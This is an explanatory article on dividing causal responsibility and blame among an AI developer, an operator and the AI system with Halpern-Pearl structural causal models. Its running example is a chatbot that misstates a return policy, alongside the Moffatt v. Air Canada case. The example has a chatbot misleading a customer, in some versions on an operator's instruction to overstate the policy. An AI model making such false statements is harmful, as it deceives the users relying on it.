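# Dividing responsibility and blame among developer, operator and AI with structural causal models

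## Background: causal models and a chatbot that misleads a customer

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation for how its value depends on the others. Computer scientists and philosophers use these models to decide whether one event caused another on a particular occasion and, since the early 2000s, to quantify how much responsibility or blame each party bears for the result. In a small example, a retailer's chatbot tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 90 days when the limit is 30, and the customer believes it.

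Four parties are involved. The *developer* is the organisation that trained and released the AI model. The *operator*, here the retailer, is the business that deploys the model and writes the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. The *AI system* produced the sentence about 90 days. The *user*, here the customer, read that sentence and formed a false belief. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise distinguishes in its constitution for Claude between itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

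A case similar to the example occurred in Canada in November 2022. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that travellers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. According to another page of the same website, they could not claim it after the trip, and the airline would not refund the difference. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay $812.02. He rejected Air Canada's denial of liability for what the chatbot told its customers, writing that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

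The tribunal decided who owed Moffatt money but did not establish why the chatbot gave a wrong answer. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was, and no developer was a party to the case. The case therefore lacks the information needed to divide responsibility between a developer and an operator, namely what each of them did and how their actions combined to produce the chatbot's answer.

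### Variables, equations, context and intervention

The example needs four variables. Each has the value 1 if the thing it stands for is present and 0 if it is absent.

- T stands for training. T = 1 means that the developer's training left the model with a trait that can lead it to overstate a policy.
- I stands for instruction. I = 1 means that the operator's standing instructions tell the model to overstate the return period.
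- S is the false statement.
- B is the user's false belief.

The equation for B is B = S, meaning that the customer holds the false belief exactly when the chatbot makes the false statement. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the equal sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the other way around. If a shop assistant corrects the customer, B becomes 0 but S stays at 1, because the chatbot still made the false statement.

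Halpern separates *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the causal model, from *endogenous* variables, whose values come from the equations. Here the exogenous variables determine T and I, and stand for whatever led the developer to train the AI as it did and the operator to write what it wrote. A *context* is one setting of all the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, a context gives every other variable exactly one value. In the running example, the context always makes T = 1 and I = 1.

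The context also holds everything the analyst takes for granted: the customer asked about returns, the true limit was 30 days, and the customer did not look it up elsewhere. Only endogenous variables can count as causes, so the customer's failure to check cannot count as a cause of the false belief unless the analyst adds a variable for it. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page, and an analyst would need this variable to take that argument into account.

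Halpern keeps the equations exact and puts any chance into the exogenous variables, because equations with probabilities in them lead to complicated definitions. A language model picks its words partly at random, so for a chatbot the exogenous variables would include the random draw behind a particular reply. Uncertainty about the reply then becomes uncertainty about the context.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves all the other equations as they are. To find out what would have happened without the instruction, we replace the equation for I with I = 0 and solve the equations again. Nothing upstream of I changes, including the retailer's reasons for wanting the instruction.

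### Three ways to produce the same sentence

The example has three versions. In all of them T = 1, I = 1 and B = S, so the chatbot says 90 days and the customer believes it. They differ only in how T and I produce S.

In the **both-needed case**, S = T and I. The retailer instructs the model to overstate the limit, and the model, as trained, follows such instructions. It would have given the true limit if it had been trained to refuse them or if the retailer had not asked for an overstatement.

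In the **either-enough case**, S = T or I. The instruction would have led any model to make the false claim, and this model would have invented the claim even without the instruction. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes this familiar fault, in which chatbots that lack an answer make up something that sounds like a real policy.

In the **backup case**, the trained habit acts only if the instruction does not. Two further variables record the route by which the statement came about. SI is 1 if the instruction produced it, and ST is 1 if the trained habit did:

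- SI = I
- ST = T and not SI
- S = SI or ST

With T = I = 1, these equations give SI = 1 and ST = 0. For example, the model might make up a return period only when its instructions omit one. The retailer's instructions gave a false period, so the model did not make one up.

Someone who could set T and I but see only S could not tell the either-enough case from the backup case, because in both, S is 0 only when T and I are both 0. The cases differ only in what happens between these inputs and S, yet they call for different verdicts about the developer.

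### Where the but-for test fails

Lawyers commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for the act. Halpern calls this but-for test perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where people sue for compensation for a wrong, and he traces it back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. To apply the test in a causal model, we make a single intervention, changing only the suspected cause, and see whether the outcome still occurs.

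The test works in the case where both factors are needed. Setting either the training (T) or the instruction (I) to 0 changes S and B to 0, so each made the difference.

The test fails in the either-enough case. If T is set to 0, the instruction still produces the statement, and if I is set to 0, the trained habit still does. The test therefore clears both the developer and the operator, because each would have misled the customer without the other, and it identifies nothing they did as a cause of the false belief. This pattern is called *overdetermination*. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) describes its symmetric form as two independent events that are each directly sufficient for the outcome.

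The test also goes wrong in the backup case, but for a different reason. If I is set to 0, SI becomes 0, which releases the habit, so ST becomes 1 and the customer still hears about 90 days. The instruction therefore fails the test even though it produced the statement. The training fails it too, because with T = 0 the instruction still produces the statement. Philosophers call this *preemption*, where one factor produces the outcome and thereby stops another from doing so. The two patterns are standard problems for any theory of causes, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses them as the two archetypes in a synthetic evaluation of its own method.

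Simply loosening the test will not fix both failures, because most people would call both the training and the instruction causes in the either-enough case, but only the instruction a cause in the backup case.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In *Causes and Explanations* (2001), Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed repairing the but-for test by letting the analyst first change some of the other variables. Such a change is called a *contingency*. In the either-enough case, the false belief would have depended on the training if the retailer had written no instruction. A further condition limits which contingencies are allowed, so that backups that were never used do not count as causes.

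The equations already contain causal claims, so using them to define causation can seem circular. Halpern and Pearl answer that the equations hold general knowledge, while the definition concerns a single event. For example, knowing that models trained in a certain way obey certain instructions is not enough to establish what misled this customer on this occasion.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, the paper that introduced the first two measures of degree, use the 2001 form. It has three conditions. X = x is a cause of an outcome in a given model and context if:

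1. **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. **AC2.** One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find a different value x′ for X and some values w′ for the variables in W, such that
   - (a) with X set to x′ and W set to w′, the outcome does not happen;
   - (b) with X set to x and W still set to w′, the outcome does happen, and it still happens if one also resets any of the variables in Z to the values they actually had.
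3. **AC3.** X = x contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

AC3 is needed because X may be a combination of several events. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire. Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz later proved that under the 2001 form a cause is always a single event, so AC3 needs no checking below. The main condition is AC2, in which Z contains the process that leads from X to the outcome and W contains the surrounding circumstances that the analyst may alter. Part (a) is the but-for test under altered circumstances.

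The standard example in the literature shows what part (b) is for. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering, the throws play the same role, so both count as causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits and another for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, which it does only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.

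Suzy's throw now qualifies as a cause, because in the contingency where Billy does not throw, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws. For Billy's throw, the corresponding contingency is that Suzy does not throw. Part (a) holds, because the bottle survives if Billy does not throw either. Part (b) fails, because it requires the bottle to shatter when Billy throws even when "Billy's rock hits" is reset to its actual value of 0, and with that reset no rock hits the bottle. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause, for the intuitive reason that his rock never touched the intact bottle.

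*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) introduced the "modified" form, which lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. This restriction makes part (b) unnecessary. Under the modified form, if two factors were each enough for the outcome, neither is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is *part of a cause*.

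The 2001 form needed revision because it counts some factors as causes even though they had no effect. In an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. A loads B's gun but B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. Under the 2001 form, A's loading counts as a cause of the death, because the analyst may imagine that B fired and C did not. A developer would be in A's position if its model would have obeyed a dishonest instruction, but nobody wrote one and the chatbot misled the customer for an unrelated reason, such as an out-of-date policy document. A 2005 version tightened part (b) to exclude A, and the modified form excludes A more simply, because B did not in fact fire. None of the three chatbot cases has this structure, so the 2001 form is safe to use on them.

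### The verdicts in the three cases

In the both-needed case, T = 1 is a cause of B = 1 without any contingency, because setting T to 0 removes the false belief and every version of the definition counts a but-for cause as a cause. The same holds for I = 1.

In the either-enough case, we can show that T = 1 is a cause by putting I in W and setting it to 0. If T = 0, the customer is not misled, so part (a) holds. If T = 1, the trained habit alone is enough to mislead the customer. S and B already have their actual values, so resetting them changes nothing and part (b) holds. By the same argument, I = 1 is also a cause. Under the modified form, the analyst may not set I to 0 because its actual value was 1, so each factor is only part of a cause.

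The backup case has the structure of the rock-throwing story, with the instruction in Suzy's place and the training in Billy's. The instruction passes the test for causation because, with T set to 0, the false belief depends on I. The modified form reaches the same result by holding ST at its actual value of 0 and then removing the instruction. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) explains this procedure by treating a cause as a but-for cause conditional on some fact that actually holds. Here, given that the trained habit did not produce the statement, the customer would not have been misled but for the instruction.

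Under the 2001 form, no choice of contingency makes the training (T = 1) a cause of the false belief. The belief can depend on T only if the instruction's route is shut, which means setting SI = 0. The habit then produces the statement when T = 1. But part (b) requires the false belief to survive when ST returns to its actual value of 0, and with SI and ST both at 0 the chatbot makes no false statement. Moving ST into W and holding it at 1 doesn't help either. T acts on S only through ST, so once ST is fixed, T makes no difference to anything, and parts (a) and (b) contradict each other. T = 1 is also not part of a cause under the modified form, because Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified form is a cause under the 2001 form.

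| Case | But-for test | 2001 form | Modified form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | T and I are causes | T and I are causes | T and I are causes |
| Either-enough | neither is a cause | T and I are causes | T and I are each part of a cause |
| Backup | neither is a cause | only I is a cause | only I is a cause |

The bottom row seems right about what caused the customer's belief, but it may seem too lenient towards the developer. The developer released a model that would have misled this customer without any help from the retailer, and it avoids being counted as a cause only because the retailer's instruction took effect first. The row is plainly incomplete as a judgment of how the developer behaved, so some of the later measures include what an agent knew and what else it could have done.

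Nobody has shown that the Halpern-Pearl definition is correct. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is correct, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that researchers have not found a universal definition and that some authors now prefer to work with several. For the chatbot, the choice between the 2001 form and the modified form matters only in the either-enough case, where it determines whether the developer and the operator are each a cause or each only part of one.

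### From causes to degrees

Under the 2001 form, the training and the instruction are both causes, whether both were needed or either was enough. But the developer alone could have prevented the false belief only if both were needed. A yes-or-no verdict cannot express that difference, which Chockler and Halpern addressed in a 2004 journal article. Their *degree of responsibility* is based on how much else would have had to change before the outcome depended on a given factor. Their *degree of blame* is how much responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it believed, or ought to have believed, before it acted.

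In 2012 the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees asked whether an agent who contributed to an outcome also had a real opportunity to avoid contributing. In 2018 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, set aside the question of what actually caused the outcome. Their *degree of blameworthiness* measures how much more likely the act made the outcome than some alternative would have, taking into account how burdensome the alternative would have been for the agent. Meir Friedenberg and Halpern extended this measure to groups in 2019. They asked how much a group was to blame for an outcome its members could have prevented by coordinating, and divided that blame among the members with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a total. In 2023 Sander Beckers brought causation back in an account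 written with AI systems in mind. On his account, an agent is responsible only if its act caused the outcome and it believed that it could have made the outcome less likely by acting differently.

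## Degree of responsibility: how many changes make one cause decisive

Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G in an election. Under the 2001 form of the Halpern-Pearl definition, everyone who voted for Mr. B is a cause of his victory, whether he won 11–0 or 6–5. But a switch by any one of them would have reversed the outcome only in the 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility quantifies this difference.

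### The definition

Take an event X = x and an outcome, in a given causal model and context.

- If X = x is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0.
- If X = x is a cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must differ from their actual values for AC2 to hold.

AC2 is the condition that the outcome depends on X under some contingency, and W contains the variables that the contingency fixes.

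An event that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0, even if it came close to causing the outcome. The analyst first decides whether the event was a cause and, if it was, works out how much else would have had to be different for it to be decisive.

The count k includes only variables that the analyst changes. AC2 also allows the analyst to put a variable into W and hold it at its actual value, which adds nothing to k. Several contingencies usually work, so k must come from the smallest. Otherwise, an analyst could lower anyone's score by choosing a contingency with unnecessary changes.

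The score is 1/(k + 1), so it is 1 when k is 0 and falls towards 0 as k grows. Chockler and Halpern do not derive this formula from a more basic principle, and any other formula that falls as k rises would rank causes in the same order. Theirs is easy to interpret, though, because when n factors are each enough for the outcome, each scores 1/n.

### Votes

With 11 voters, a candidate needs six votes to win. When Mr. B wins 11–0, any one vote for him becomes decisive if five of the other ten voters switch to Mr. G, because the count is then 6–5 and one more switch would make Mr. G the winner. Four switches are not enough, because the count would be 7–4 and Mr. B would still win after one more. So k, the smallest number of changes that makes a vote decisive, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1) = 1/6.

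In a 6–5 vote, nobody else has to switch, so k = 0 and each of Mr. B's six voters scores 1. The five people who voted for Mr. G score 0, because their votes did not cause Mr. B's victory. In a 1001–0 vote, 500 others have to switch to make the count 501–500, so each voter scores 1/501.

In all of these elections, if the winner gets *a* votes, the loser gets *b*, and the total is odd, then *k* = (*a* − *b* − 1)/2 and each voter for the winner scores 2/(*a* − *b* + 1). The score depends only on the margin, so the single voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each voter for the winner in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that a voter in the larger election may well feel less responsible, and they mention the Shapley value as a possible way to distinguish the two cases.

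Elections also expose a weakness in the 2001 form. Halpern's 2015 paper repeats an example from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17–2. The two people who voted for B are not causes of A's victory. Under the 2001 form, however, they become causes if there is a third candidate, C, even though nobody votes for C. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of B's voters could have produced a tie by switching to C as well. The degree of responsibility is then 1/9 for B's voters and 1/8 for A's voters, which is absurd. The modified form avoids this result because it does not let the analyst suppose that some of A's voters chose C.

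### The chatbot's scores

In the running example, the outcome is the customer's false belief, B = 1. The calculation takes the equations and the context as known, so what the developer or the retailer could have foreseen does not affect the result.

In the both-needed case (S = T and I), T, I and S are each a but-for cause of the false belief, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

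**Either-enough (S = T or I).** Neither T nor I passes the but-for test, even if we hold other variables at their actual values, so k cannot be 0. If we set I to 0, the belief depends on T. This changes one variable, so k = 1 and the training scores 1/2. The instruction also scores 1/2, by symmetry. S again scores 1.

In the backup case, the trained habit acts only if the instruction does not. If we hold ST at its actual value of 0, the false belief depends on the instruction. No variable in W differs from its actual value, so k = 0 and the instruction scores 1. S also scores 1. The training scores 0 because it is not a cause.

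| Case | Training (T) | Instruction (I) | False statement (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either-enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Halpern says a score of 1 means that the outcome directly depends on the event, and that all other causes score less. The instruction scores 1 in the backup case, yet the customer would still have heard about 90 days if the retailer had deleted it. The instruction gets this score only because holding ST at 0 does not count as a change. This contingency is strange because the instruction is absent and the habit is present, but for no stated reason the habit has no effect.

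Chockler and Halpern noticed the same oddity in the story of Suzy and Billy, where the contingency is that Billy, a perfect shot, throws and misses. They let the analyst rule out such settings as not "allowable". Suzy's throw is then decisive only if Billy does not throw, which is one change, so her score drops from 1 to 1/2. If we rule out the silent habit in the same way, the instruction's score also drops to 1/2, while the training's score stays at 0.

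Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, raise a more fundamental objection. They argue that nobody chooses whether Billy's stone hits, so the miss can't be ascribed to anyone's agency, and that a theory of responsibility should only compare what agents did with what they could have done instead. They hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible, as most people would hold two assassins who independently shot the same victim, whichever bullet arrived first. By that reasoning, the developer and the retailer would be equally responsible in the backup case. This may be the better view of how the two behaved, but it leaves out the fact that only the retailer's instruction produced the sentence the customer read.

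### Scores are not shares

The scores need not add up to 1, because each comes from a separate calculation about a separate event. The scores of the training and the instruction add up to 2 in the case where both are needed and to 1 in the other two cases. The winning voters' scores add up to 11/6 after an 11–0 election and to 6 after a 6–5 one.

Degrees of responsibility cannot always be used directly as shares of a bill. Chockler and Halpern suppose that the bottle was worth $100. If both rocks hit it together and either alone would have broken it, Suzy and Billy each score 1/2, and charging them $50 each seems natural. If it took both rocks to break the bottle, each scores 1, but they obviously do not owe $200 between them. Dividing each score by the total gives each of them half in both situations, which erases the difference that the measure was meant to express.

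American tort law often assigns responsibility differently. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the bottle's owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money. Chockler and Halpern add that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible even if Suzy's rock struck first, although his score would then be 0. A developer whose training scored 0 in the backup case could likewise still be held responsible in court.

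### The false statement always scores 1

S has a degree of responsibility of 1 in every row of the table, and would however T and I combined. Because B = S, the statement is the only direct cause of the belief, so removing the statement removes the belief without any other change.

The statement's score of 1 does not show that the AI system is the party most responsible. The definition applies to any event that a variable can represent, whether or not an agent is involved. If the retailer had printed the wrong return period on a paper receipt, the printing would also score 1. The training and the instruction also come before the statement in the causal chain. When both are needed, the scores of 1 for S and T therefore describe two points on the same causal path rather than competing contributions.

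The statement scores less if the customer has a second source for the false belief. Suppose the retailer's returns page also listed 90 days and the customer read both. Either the page or the chatbot's reply would have been enough to mislead the customer, so each would score 1/2. In Moffatt's case, by contrast, the other page on Air Canada's website gave the correct rule, so only the chatbot's answer could have misled him.

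### Scores under the modified definition

Under the modified form, the analyst never changes a variable in W, so k would always be 0 and the original formula would give every cause a score of 1. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a restated version. An event that is not part of any cause scores 0. Any other event scores 1/k, where k is now the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables held fixed. The analyst again uses the smallest possible k.

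In their examples, a plan fails because it needs n tasks and nobody performs any of them. Doing one task would not have saved the plan, so the n omissions together are the cause, and each has responsibility 1/n. In the 11–0 election, each voter's responsibility is still 1/6, because any six of Mr. B's voters together form a cause of his victory.

For the chatbot, the two versions differ in one score. In the both-needed case, T and I still score 1. In the either-enough case, they form a single cause with two parts, so each scores 1/2. In the backup case, the instruction is a cause by itself, but only with ST held fixed. The restated version counts a variable held fixed the same as a variable changed, which the earlier version did not, so k = 2 and the instruction scores 1/2 instead of 1. The restated version therefore does not assign full responsibility to an instruction whose removal would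 not have helped the customer. But it gives the retailer the same 1/2 whether its instruction was the only cause of the false belief or one of two.

These scores all apply to events, but a developer may have taken several relevant actions. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which studies teams of agents acting on partial information, therefore adapts the measure to agents. An agent scores 0 if none of its actions is part of a cause. Otherwise the score depends on the size of the cause, the size of the contingency, and how much the agent took part.

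The same paper notes that the measure ignores how many different contingencies would work. After the 11–0 election, there are 252 ways to pick the five other voters who must switch to make a given voter decisive. If a machine has six faults, each enough to crash it, one fault becomes decisive only when the other five are absent, so only one contingency works. The voter and the fault both score 1/6.

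### Redundancy in hardware and software

Engineers have used the measure in model checking, which has nothing to do with moral fault. A model-checking tool establishes whether a chip or program design meets a formal specification in every possible run. If the design passes, engineers want to know which parts of it mattered. A common coverage check changes one element at a time to see whether the specification then fails. This is the but-for test, so it overlooks any element that has a backup.

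*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) gives the example of a specification that every request eventually receives a grant. In one design, a single request is followed by three grants. The specification still holds if any one grant is removed, so the coverage check counts none of them as covered. Under the 2001 definition, each grant is a cause with a score of 1/3, because the specification depends on it once the other two are removed.

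According to Chockler and Halpern, something is usually wrong when many elements have low scores. The system may have needed three grants, in which case the specification should have required them, or the design may contain redundant states. But low scores are the aim in fault tolerance. If each grant scores 1/3, the system survives the failure of any two. A component that scores 1 is a single point of failure.

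In this example the system works, whereas in the running example something goes wrong. We can change the chatbot example so that its outcome is also good. Suppose the developer trained the model to refuse to state false return periods, the retailer also filters its replies, and either safeguard alone is enough to keep the customer correctly informed. Each safeguard then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the customer's true belief, and either can fail without harm as long as the other works.

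Chockler also describes a use at Intel, where one verification method starts by treating most of a circuit's values as unknown, and engineers fill them in by hand until the output is determined. An algorithm that filled in the values in order of their approximate degree of responsibility did better than the manual method.

### How hard the score is to compute

The scores can be worked out on paper for four or six variables, but the number of possible contingencies grows rapidly in larger models. Complexity theorists group such problems into classes by difficulty. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. In the harder class Σ₂ᴾ, checking a proposed solution can itself require solving a problem about as hard as those in NP. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

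Under the 2001 form of the definition, Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved that deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete in binary models, where every variable has two values, and Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general. A binary search can then find the degree of responsibility by repeatedly asking whether it is at least some value and narrowing the range. A model with n variables allows only about n different degrees, so about log₂ n questions are enough, or ten for a thousand variables, but each question is hard to answer.

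*What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, by Chockler, Halpern and Orna Kupferman, proves that computing the degree of responsibility in binary models is complete for FP^NP[log n], the class of problems solvable by this kind of search with an NP solver. Chockler and Halpern's own article proves the matching result for general models, with a Σ₂ᴾ solver instead.

The computational difficulty depends on the definition of cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) show in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that binary models lose their advantage under the 2005 definition, because the search needs a Σ₂ᴾ solver in both binary and non-binary models, even for causes that are single events. Halpern proved in 2015 that under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is only NP-complete.

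Alechina and colleagues found easier special cases for the modified form. If the equations contain no negation, deciding causation takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model, but finding the degree of responsibility remains NP-complete. If the equations use only "and", both problems take polynomial time. The chatbot example illustrates all the levels, since the both-needed case uses only "and", the either-enough case needs "or", and the backup case needs "not".

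Chockler writes that computing every score is intractable for all but very small systems. Engineers instead set a threshold and look only for causes that score above it. They then consider only contingencies with a few changes, which makes the work manageable for real systems.

### Does causation come in degrees?

Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees. Alex Kaiserman argued in 2016 that causes produce an effect collectively, much as several people surround a tree. Alice cannot surround the tree more than Bob does, and in his view one event cannot be more of a cause than another, although it may contribute more. Braham and van Hees had defended degrees of causal contribution in 2009, treating a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

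In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio considers whether some causes contribute more than others because the answer affects who is liable to attack in war. Jeff McMahan and Cécile Fabre hold that civilians are not liable because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. Their argument assumes that causal contributions vary in size, which Sartorio denies.

In her main argument, as Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) present it in *Degrees of Token Causality*, Sartorio compares two shootings. In one, two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim. In the other, it takes both bullets. An assassin contributed more in the second shooting if a bigger cause is one that comes closer to being necessary, but more in the first if it is one that comes closer to being sufficient. Sartorio sees no general way to choose between these standards.

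The shootings have the same structure as the either-enough and both-needed cases, so the objection applies to Chockler and Halpern's measure, which ranks causes by how close they are to being necessary. One could instead rank them by how close they are to being sufficient, and nothing in the causal model favours either ranking. Let m be the number of other factors that must be present before the developer's training guarantees the false belief, and let the training's score be 1/(m + 1). The training then scores 1 in the either-enough case and 1/2 in the both-needed case, the reverse of the table.

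This rules out reading 1/2 as "half as much causation", but it is a much weaker objection to reading the measure as a count of changes. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and they call the cause of an 11–0 victory "diffuse". If the measure counts changes, each of the 11 voters is fully a cause, and 1/6 reflects how many other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive. The count based on sufficiency measures something else, so it does not conflict with this one.

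Defending the score this way means it cannot also measure how much each party contributed. In another example from Halpern's 2015 paper, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Both companies score 1 if it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish and 1/2 if it takes 50, even though A dumped more. If it takes 80 kilograms, A scores 1, and B's score depends on what A could have done. B scores 0 if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but 1/2 under the 2001 form if A could also have dumped, say, 50.

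Chockler and Halpern tried to account for the size of each contribution by attaching weights to variables. In their example, one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another leaves 100, and the porch, which can bear 999, collapses. They state that each person scores 1/2, but this looks like a slip, because removing either load would have saved the porch, so each scores 1. Their weighted formula divides the weight of X by the weight of X plus the weight of the lightest set W that satisfies AC2. Here W is empty, so both people still score 1. The weights affect the scores only if each load was enough by itself to collapse the porch. If the porch could bear only 50 pounds, the scores would be 9/10 and 1/10.

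Illari and colleagues answer Sartorio by dropping the demand for a single correct scale. Sam Baron and co-authors had argued in 2025 that the variety of possible measures counts against there being degrees of causation at all. Illari and colleagues reply that scientists facing dozens of causes need a way to pick out the important ones, and that several measures can each be useful for this even if they give different results. They also point to experiments in which people readily grade causes. But they agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot set degrees of moral responsibility, and they cite Sara Bernstein's 2017 survey of reasons for doubting that any metaphysics of causation could do so. Chockler and Halpern never claimed that their measure could do this, and they deliberately left intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions.

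## Degree of blame: responsibility averaged over what an agent knew

The degree of blame, Chockler and Halpern's second measure, accounts for what an agent did not know when it acted. The degree of responsibility treats the facts as settled, but neither party in the chatbot example knew all of them. When the developer trained the model, it did not know what the retailer would later tell the model to say, and the retailer wrote its instructions without knowing exactly what the training had done.

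### The definition

An agent can be uncertain about the facts of the case or about how the world works. For example, a doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, or that a certain drug harms people who have it. In a causal model, ignorance of the patient's blood pressure is uncertainty about the context, and ignorance of the drug's effect is uncertainty about the equations.

An *epistemic state* covers both. It consists of a set K of situations that the agent considers possible before acting, and a probability Pr for each. A situation is a causal model M together with a context u. The degree of blame of setting X to x for an outcome is then

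db = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M with X set to x, u)

where the sum runs over every situation in K, and dr is the degree of responsibility of X = x for the outcome. In other words, we suppose in each situation that the agent acts, work out how responsible the act would be, weight that score by the situation's probability, and add up the results. A situation in which the act would not cause the outcome contributes 0.

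The formula treats the act as done in every situation. In an informal example, Halpern gives equal probability to three contexts for a forest fire, all with lightning. In the first, nobody drops a match. In the second, an arsonist drops one, and either the match or the lightning would have been enough. In the third, the fire needs both. He scores the match 0, 1/2 and 1, which averages to 1/2. But under the formal definition, the arsonist drops a match in the first context too, which raises the score there to 1/2 and the degree of blame to 2/3. The formal version seems better for judging an act, since an arsonist's blame for dropping a match shouldn't fall just because he might not have dropped it.

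Computing the degree of blame takes one responsibility calculation per situation. These calculations are independent, so they can run in parallel. Chockler and Halpern prove that the problem is complete for the class of functions computable in polynomial time with parallel queries to a Σ₂ᴾ solver, or to an NP solver if all the variables are binary.

### The firing squad

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with an example they credit to Tim Williamson. Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds a live bullet and the other nine hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0.

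Each marksman considers ten situations possible, one for each rifle that might hold the bullet. If he thinks they are equally likely, his degree of blame is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. All ten are equally to blame, although only one killed the prisoner.

A marksman's degree of blame is the probability he gives to his own rifle holding the live bullet, regardless of which rifle actually holds it. If he is certain that he has a blank but his shot kills the prisoner, his responsibility is 1 and his blame is 0, and these values are reversed if he fires a blank while certain that he has the live bullet. Chockler and Halpern also describe a child who pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child's responsibility is 1, but on reasonable assumptions about what he knew, his blame may well be 0.

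### The chatbot's scores

Suppose that before training the model, the developer thinks there is a 0.05 probability that the operator will write the false instruction (I = 1). Before writing it, the operator thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the model is disposed to make the false claim (T = 1). Both know how T and I combine. The developer's act is setting T to 1, the operator's act is setting I to 1, and the outcome is the customer's false belief.

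| Case | Developer's degree of blame | Operator's degree of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| Either-enough | 0.05 × 1/2 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.975 | 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Backup | 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 |

The first term in each sum covers the possibility that the other party's factor is present, and the second that it is absent. In the either-enough case, for example, the developer thinks there is a 95% chance of no false instruction. The developer's training would then be the only cause of the false belief and score 1.

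The developer's blame differs sharply from its responsibility in two of the cases. When both factors are needed, its responsibility is 1 but its blame is 0.05, because it had little reason to expect the instruction. In the backup case, its responsibility is 0 but its blame is 0.95. This high blame score partly answers the complaint that the causal verdict lets the developer off too lightly, because blame reflects what the developer expected its model to do.

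Like degrees of responsibility, these numbers need not add up to 1, and in the either-enough case they add up to 1.575. Any doubts about the scores used to calculate them also apply to the results. The operator's value of 1 in the backup case depends on the odd contingency in which the trained habit is present but does nothing. If we rule that contingency out, the operator's blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the same as in the either-enough case.

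The developer might not know which of the three cases it is in. If it gives each a probability of 1/3, its degree of blame is the average of its three scores, or about 0.66. The operator's would be 0.8. The table has no column for the AI system, because whether the system has an epistemic state at all is a separate question.

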